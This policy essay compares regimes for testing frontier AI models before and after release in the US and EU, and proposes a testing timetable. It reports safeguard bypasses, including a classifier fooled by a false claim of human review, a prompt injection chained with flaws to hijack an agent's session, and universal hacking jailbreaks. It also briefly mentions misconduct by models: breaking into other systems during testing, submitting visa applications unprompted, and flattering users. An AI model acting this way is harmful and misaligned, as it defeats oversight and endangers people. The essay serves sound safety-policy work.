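The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers keep control of their release dates. By late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was arguing that the order had made preapproval compulsory in practice. Its evidence was the suspension of Fable 5 and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested.

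WilmerHale is right about the order's text. The government used export controls to stop Fable 5 after its public release, and didn't need the order to do so. But a company deciding whether to volunteer a model knows that officials have such powers and have used them, so refusing is riskier than the word "voluntary" suggests.

### The secret framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the details of the review. They finished on time, and on 4 August the White House briefed leading AI companies. An official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

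CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that it took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers. There was no sign of a published or revised version by early December.

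Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the benchmark questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn from them which abilities worry the government most. Companies also want confidentiality, as they do when they share unreleased models with private evaluators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

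Critics mostly accept that parts of the White House AI framework should stay secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, conceded that officials might have good reasons to withhold some of it. They wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public, and argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

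Some evidence supports that objection. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* anticipated this problem on the day of the meeting.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the thresholds in these controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how officials ran their tests. De Mooy wants the same for AI, along with a fixed maximum period after which the developer is presumed free to release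 the model. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to cite a legal power and explain their reasons.

Secrecy is harder to justify for the timing rules than for any other part of the framework. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing when the 30 days start, what can extend them or what happens on day 31. Developers and their customers need this information to plan. De Mooy's proposal includes a presumption of release, but it also allows a limited delay for testers to gather more evidence if they find something alarming on the last day.

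Another worry is that nobody checks the NSA. Its director helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it, so there may be no one outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would take more time, which would be a real drawback if everyone had to share the same 30 days.

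The public may also have lost a source of information about government testing. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

One federal instruction does not depend on a release date. In October the administration's new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour involving their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A State Department spokesman said the task force was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. If a test led to the instruction, the instruction presumably covers models that the public can't use yet.

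### What the companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that monitoring, and to have an independent board committee oversee the work. Each also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended.

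This is a promise to audit the company's controls, not to test each new model. Auditing controls is arguably more urgent after a summer in which models broke into other companies' systems during training and testing. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on its hacking tests. But an auditor could also approve a company's controls without ever seeing the model it launches a month later.

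The accord contains no dates. It also has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign it.

The choice of auditor matters because the field is small and its members have many ties to the companies. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. The published accord would not stop a company from counting such a firm as independent.

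Stan (2026) reports the first deadlines, set on 3 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

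So a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will check. Its board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything to report. That may be unavoidable in a first round, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies have not promised to delay a release until the audits are done.

A company can act without an outside veto in the accord. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that, the day before the signing, OpenAI held back its planned Astra 6.1 model because internal tests had found that it fell short of safety standards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI both ran the tests and made the decision.

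### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group. These developers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused.

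A developer that has signed the Code commits to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model before launch. It can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

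Under the guideline, evaluation teams should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, though the developer can argue that a particular evaluation needs less. This is not a waiting period before launch. The main deadline is for the developer's safety report, which the EU's AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later, so regulators may not see the complete case for a model's safety until three weeks after the public starts using it.

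The Code is unusually specific about what happens next. Developers commit to monitoring a model while it is on the market and to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on sale
- the model's written reasoning, if available
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Developers also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith testing, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days after learning of it. Anthropic and OpenAI's private bounties set no such limit. It's unclear whether a bounty hunter would count as an independent evaluator under the Code, since the developer can set criteria for who gets this access.

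For its most capable models, a developer should generally update the safety report at least every six months, and sooner if something important changes. The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
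| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to health or property | 15 days |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

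These are the strongest formal powers in any of the regimes, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. The Commission would usually act against a model that people are already using, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as recommended but not required. The Code makes it somewhat more than a recommendation for companies that sign, but a company can decline to sign and try to show compliance in another way.

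### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year.

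They must also publish a report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by reporting that none took part. It also doesn't have to report how many days the evaluators had, so a reader couldn't tell whether they worked for four days or a month.

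SB 53's definition of deployment is broader than public release. It includes making a model available to another organisation for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited preview for companies using the model to protect their networks would therefore seem to count. The report would then be due before the preview, possibly months before the public gets the model.

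The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is similar to the quarterly reporting that some critics of release deadlines want, but the public doesn't see the summaries and nobody outside the company has to check them.

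After a "critical safety incident", the developer has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives the state no power to block a launch.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will be similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to that law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators originally passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed changes removed that ban. It was the closest either state had come to a legal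 test for release.

Early drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators dropped the requirement from both bills before passing them.

A training threshold may also miss models that matter. De Mooy notes that more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, and that further training that uses little computing power can change what a model can do without crossing the threshold. The threshold does help with timing, because a developer can tell before training begins whether it will probably have to comply, which nobody can know with the NSA's classified test of hacking ability.

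### Audit bills in Congress

Federal audit rules are more likely than they were a year ago, though none has passed. A June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing for the most capable systems. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) followed in July, and its full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation".

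Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Such an audit would have to happen during development rather than at launch. The bill would override only weaker state laws, so California and New York could keep any stricter rules. Trahan's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

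### Faults that fall between the deadlines

Most of these rules require more before release than afterwards, partly because an official can easily check whether a report came out by the launch date, while a fault can turn up at any time and a regulator may never hear of it. The American rules rarely require testing by outsiders at either stage.

A researcher might find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons a month after a launch, before anyone has misused it. Executive Order 14409 provides for no testing at that stage, and its review covers only hacking. The jailbreak alone probably isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law's definition mostly requires an injury, a catastrophe that has begun, or a model that deceives its developer. CAISI could test the jailbreak if someone reported it, but its agreements are voluntary. In Europe, the developer's monitoring should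 detect the problem, and the finding might force an update to the safety report, but the deadlines for incident reports would start only after serious harm had occurred.

None of these regimes requires a developer to run a bounty, pay researchers or fix a reported jailbreak by a set date. xAI's automated reply to a report of a chemical-weapons jailbreak would not, by itself, have clearly violated any of them. For the most dangerous faults, a reporting duty that begins only after harm occurs comes too late. It would be more useful to require action when a tester first reports the fault.

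The state laws also leave out most ordinary faults because they concern catastrophic risks. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its chatbot flatter millions of people. An update like that would require a safety report only if it substantially modified the model, and even then the report wouldn't have to mention the flattery.

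## How the two phases can be joined

Some developers have kept the same outsiders working on a model from its first audit until months after its launch, though none of these rules requires it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran a limited preview between the two phases.

In a limited preview, approved organisations use the model for their own work before its public release. A preview can bring in hundreds of engineers with real code and awkward old software, whereas an audit team runs only the tests it has time for. The engineers are therefore more likely than the auditors to hit a fault that depends on an unusual tool or a very long task. They also notice when a safeguard blocks honest work, a problem that bounties don't pay people to report. The developer can still withdraw their access, because it knows who they are and runs the model on its own servers.

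### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried an early version of this with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would misuse. It published the model in four sizes, starting with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February 2019 and ending with 1.5 billion in November. Before publishing the largest version, OpenAI shared it with four research organisations. In August, it said that the organisations' findings, or misuse of the versions already public, could change its plans.

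Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2. The scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and the small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. The Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI released the largest model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had never said which finding would stop the release, so it's hard to know whether the partners could have stopped it. Delaying the release could also only help for so long, since more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated the model.

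### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike among them. The model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to use it first. Commentators mostly accepted this reasoning. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary, and thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considered the danger much more concrete than the one that had delayed GPT-2.

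Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But these faults were in the partners' software, so the numbers are poor evidence of how well a preview finds faults in a model.

A longer preview protects people only if somebody has time to fix the bugs it finds, and repairs were much slower than discoveries. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to their maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

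The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. It also wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards good enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 seven days later. Either the safeguards were nearly finished, or Anthropic settled for broad blocks instead of the precise ones it had wanted, as it did for biology.

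Outsiders also used breached data to reach the restricted preview model on the day of the announcement, apparently by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. They don't seem to have used the model for attacks, but a developer can withdraw access only from people it knows about.

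### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI held a shorter preview of GPT-5.6 after two White House offices asked it in late June 2026 to limit the model to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first such request before an American model's launch. The preview opened to about 20 companies on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback on them.

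CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. News reports said the administration then approved the release. A White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* that companies don't need such permission. OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Of the two system cards, only the final one, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), states that the hacking safeguards on Sol, the strongest version, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It also describes a new option that lets users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. This suggests that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview.

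However, one measurement hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the monitoring system caught 81.6% of a difficult set of hacking examples, and the final card reports 80.6%. The set may have changed, and a safeguard can improve in ways that this test doesn't measure. Without a list of changes, outsiders can't tell what the preview achieved.

The red teaming started before the preview, and four private firms had access from 3 June. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attack, which a real attacker can't do. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

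UK AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. So OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that a skilled team could probably break its hacking safeguards again. That may have been defensible, since the testers had help that attackers lack and the company judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out full attacks. But the end of the preview doesn't mean testers had run out of jailbreaks.

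The preview delayed access for most customers by 13 days. OpenAI objected more to the precedent than to the delay, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and the people defending computer networks. Altman was more relaxed on launch day and called government testing good if it is "understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 process was fairly quick, but without published criteria for approving customers, it was neither understandable nor demonstrably fair.

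OpenAI's objection is reasonable for a preview with no fixed end, but weaker for a two-week preview of a model with new hacking abilities, especially when testers are still breaking the safeguards within hours.

### What each phase can hand to the next

The clearest example of outside testers working both before and after release is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in 2025, which helped the team learn how the system was built. CAISI then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. The flaws looked useless at first because other protections blocked them, but CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according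 to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

A team that works both before and after the launch can examine the finished product without first having to learn the system.

UK AISI's work on biological safeguards that year ran from May through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week and more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI used the jailbreaks the testers found to measure and improve its monitoring, so the audit directly affected what the company could detect after release. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques, and developing an attack set off so many warnings that account monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. This result is more useful than a pass or fail because the monitoring team can learn from it which warnings to take seriously.

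CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. In one attack, falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material was enough to get past a classifier. Another jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of blocking that one method. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) also describes how public bounties bring in many varied reports while expert teams look for subtler attacks. An audit can therefore set a bounty's scope. If the experts find that a classifier is weak against disguised text, the developer can fix that and then pay the public to look for new ways to disguise it.

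Both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to describe the work as a success. NIST also credits CAISI's evaluations with concrete security improvements, but no source lists the findings that a company chose not to fix.

Developers can also use material from a released model to test the next one. OpenAI says it reproduces and fixes newly reported jailbreaks, then adds them to its standing evaluations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it also took users' past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. Software then checked the new answers for forbidden content. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy, and that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

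When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in this way, the typical estimate was within a factor of 1.2 of what the model had done. That test used an old model, and people may use a new one differently. The simulation also omits images and the conversations of users who opted out. Even so, it gives testers something close to ordinary use before anyone outside has used the model.

A handover can also fail. UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5, the previous model, to help with hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, The Decoder reports. A developer needs to leave time for outsiders to test the fixes as well as find the flaws.

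### A timetable for a dangerous model

The table shows how a developer could join the two phases for a model that has strong biological or hacking abilities and will run on the developer's servers. The durations are illustrative.

| When | Task | Access | Stopping rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 8 to 5 before release | Two outside teams measure how much the model would help an attacker | Helpful-only checkpoint, written reasoning, the developer's own results | Hold the launch if the model gives serious help that no planned safeguard covers | The board's safety committee, after reading the teams' own summaries |
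| Weeks 7 to 5 | Government testers and an invited bounty attack the safeguards | Unreleased classifiers on a model that is already public | End the round when the same testers fail to break the repairs within an agreed number of hours | Head of safeguards |
| Weeks 4 to 2 | Limited preview | Near-final product for approved organisations | Withdraw access after a theft or serious misuse; extend the preview if safeguards block too much honest work | Security officer on duty for withdrawal, head of safeguards for extension |
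| Last week | The earlier testers check the repairs | The exact configuration that will go on sale | Launch only when they confirm that it meets the agreed limits | The board's safety committee |
| Release to week 4 | Bounty on the live product, with extra monitoring | Public product; earlier testers keep their deeper access | Check severe reports within a day and restrict the affected ability until a repair passes | Security officer on duty |
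| Month 3 | Short repeat audit | Current version, with and without safeguards | Restrict any ability that the safeguards no longer cover | The board's safety committee |
| Month 6 | Staff and outside testers turn the reports into tests for the next model | Full fault reports, including the methods | Keep the bounty open while the model is on sale | Head of safeguards |

The first four weeks are long enough to meet the EU code's guideline for most evaluations, and the US government's access window would roughly coincide with them. Staff will probably be using the model by then, so the company's internal monitoring and periodic reviews have to run separately from this schedule.

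Suppose the two teams find that the model is unusually good at working out why a virus experiment failed, but adds little to what a textbook offers on other questions. The bounty's questions should concentrate on failed experiments, and the monitoring team should look for users who repeatedly ask about them. During the preview, a vaccine laboratory complains that the classifier blocks half its work, so the developer narrows it. In the last week, the testers find that the narrower classifier lets through a jailbreak from week 6, and the launch slips by a few days. Two months after release, a bounty hunter finds another jailbreak, and the developer blocks it and writes 50 variations for testing the next model.

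For hacking, the preview may need to be longer. If a serious bug takes two weeks to patch, a bug that a partner finds in the third week will still be unpatched at launch. The developer could extend the preview until partners have patched an agreed share of the worst bugs, with a final date so that one slow partner can't hold up everyone else. A biological preview gives partners nothing to patch, so it's mainly useful for finding out whether scientists can do their work.

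The hardest part to write is the limit for launch. GPT-5.6 would have failed a limit of "no universal jailbreaks" in every round, and an expert team with inside information may always find one eventually. For hacking, a developer could instead require that such a team needs at least, say, 40 hours to find one and sets off enough warnings for the company to suspend an ordinary account. GPT-5.6 would probably have failed at least the time requirement. For a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, a confirmed universal jailbreak should stop the launch however long it took to find.

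Everyone in the last column works for the developer or sits on its board. That reflects the law in most places, but it leaves the developer free to ignore its own rule. The contract should therefore let the outside teams say publicly that the developer launched against their advice, as long as they don't reveal how to exploit the fault.

### Low-risk updates and open weights

A small update can take less than eight weeks. For models far from a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders may only need to check the developer's evidence. The developer could rerun its saved attacks, simulate the update on past conversations, and ask one outside team to review the results over a few days. It could then skip the preview and release the update to a small share of users first, with the old version ready to restore. The product manager could make the decision unless a tester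 objects, in which case the head of safeguards would decide.

GPT-4o's flattering update would have looked low-risk, and it passed a trial with a small share of users. The simulation would have helped only if OpenAI had set the software to look for flattery, so a short process should search for known bad habits as well as dangerous abilities. Testers also need to be able to stop an update because it feels wrong, even if they can't yet say why.

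The developer of an open-weight model has to schedule nearly all the outside testing before release. The preview can still take place on the developer's servers, where the developer can withdraw access, but it must end before anyone downloads the weights. Few outsiders have the computers to fine-tune a large model, so OpenAI ran the fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss itself and had outsiders review them. A developer could also let bounty hunters fine-tune the model on its servers and pay them for any dangerous ability they bring out.

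Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, so the developer should keep them private if the teams disagree about whether the model gives serious help. It could still sell access by running the model as a hosted service for six months, which would give it time to learn from real use before the board decides whether to release the weights. However, this would delay the researchers and small companies who most want their own copy.

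### Cost, scarce testers and frequent releases

The full sequence is expensive, and there may not be enough people to do it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that experts in both AI testing and a field such as biology are rare. If six companies each released a dangerous model every four weeks, and each model needed two outside teams for five weeks before launch, 15 teams would be busy all year, even without repeat audits.

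Keeping the same testers reduces the work. OpenAI notes that red-teamers who return for each launch already know its rules and systems. But returning testers can run out of new ideas, as bounty hunters do, so replacing one team every year or so would be worthwhile. Developers could also pay into a common fund for training evaluators, which would cost them far less than a delayed launch.

A more serious objection to previews is that they favour some companies over others. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, and they got a powerful tool months before their smaller competitors. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but its expanded programme had about 200 partners. It had a fair reason to start with widely used software, because fixing a popular browser protects people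 who never use the model. That reason doesn't apply to a partner that mainly uses its early access to build a better product.

With GPT-5.6, the government also helped decide which companies got access. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that a system without published criteria or a way to appeal would let officials favour some companies over others. A developer could publish its criteria, reserve places for hospitals and open-source maintainers, and limit early access to defensive work or testing. It could also scan software for organisations that don't qualify, as Anthropic did for open-source projects, provided it also helps fix the flaws it finds.

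A developer that releases a model every month can't spend eight weeks testing each one unless it tests several at once. It could reserve the full sequence for models with a large increase in ability or a new kind of access, such as control of other software. The releases in between would get the shorter process, and the permanent bounty would cover every release. The developer should compare each release with the last model that went through the full sequence. If it compared each one only with the release before, a model could gain a dangerous ability over ten updates that each looked too small to need the full sequence.
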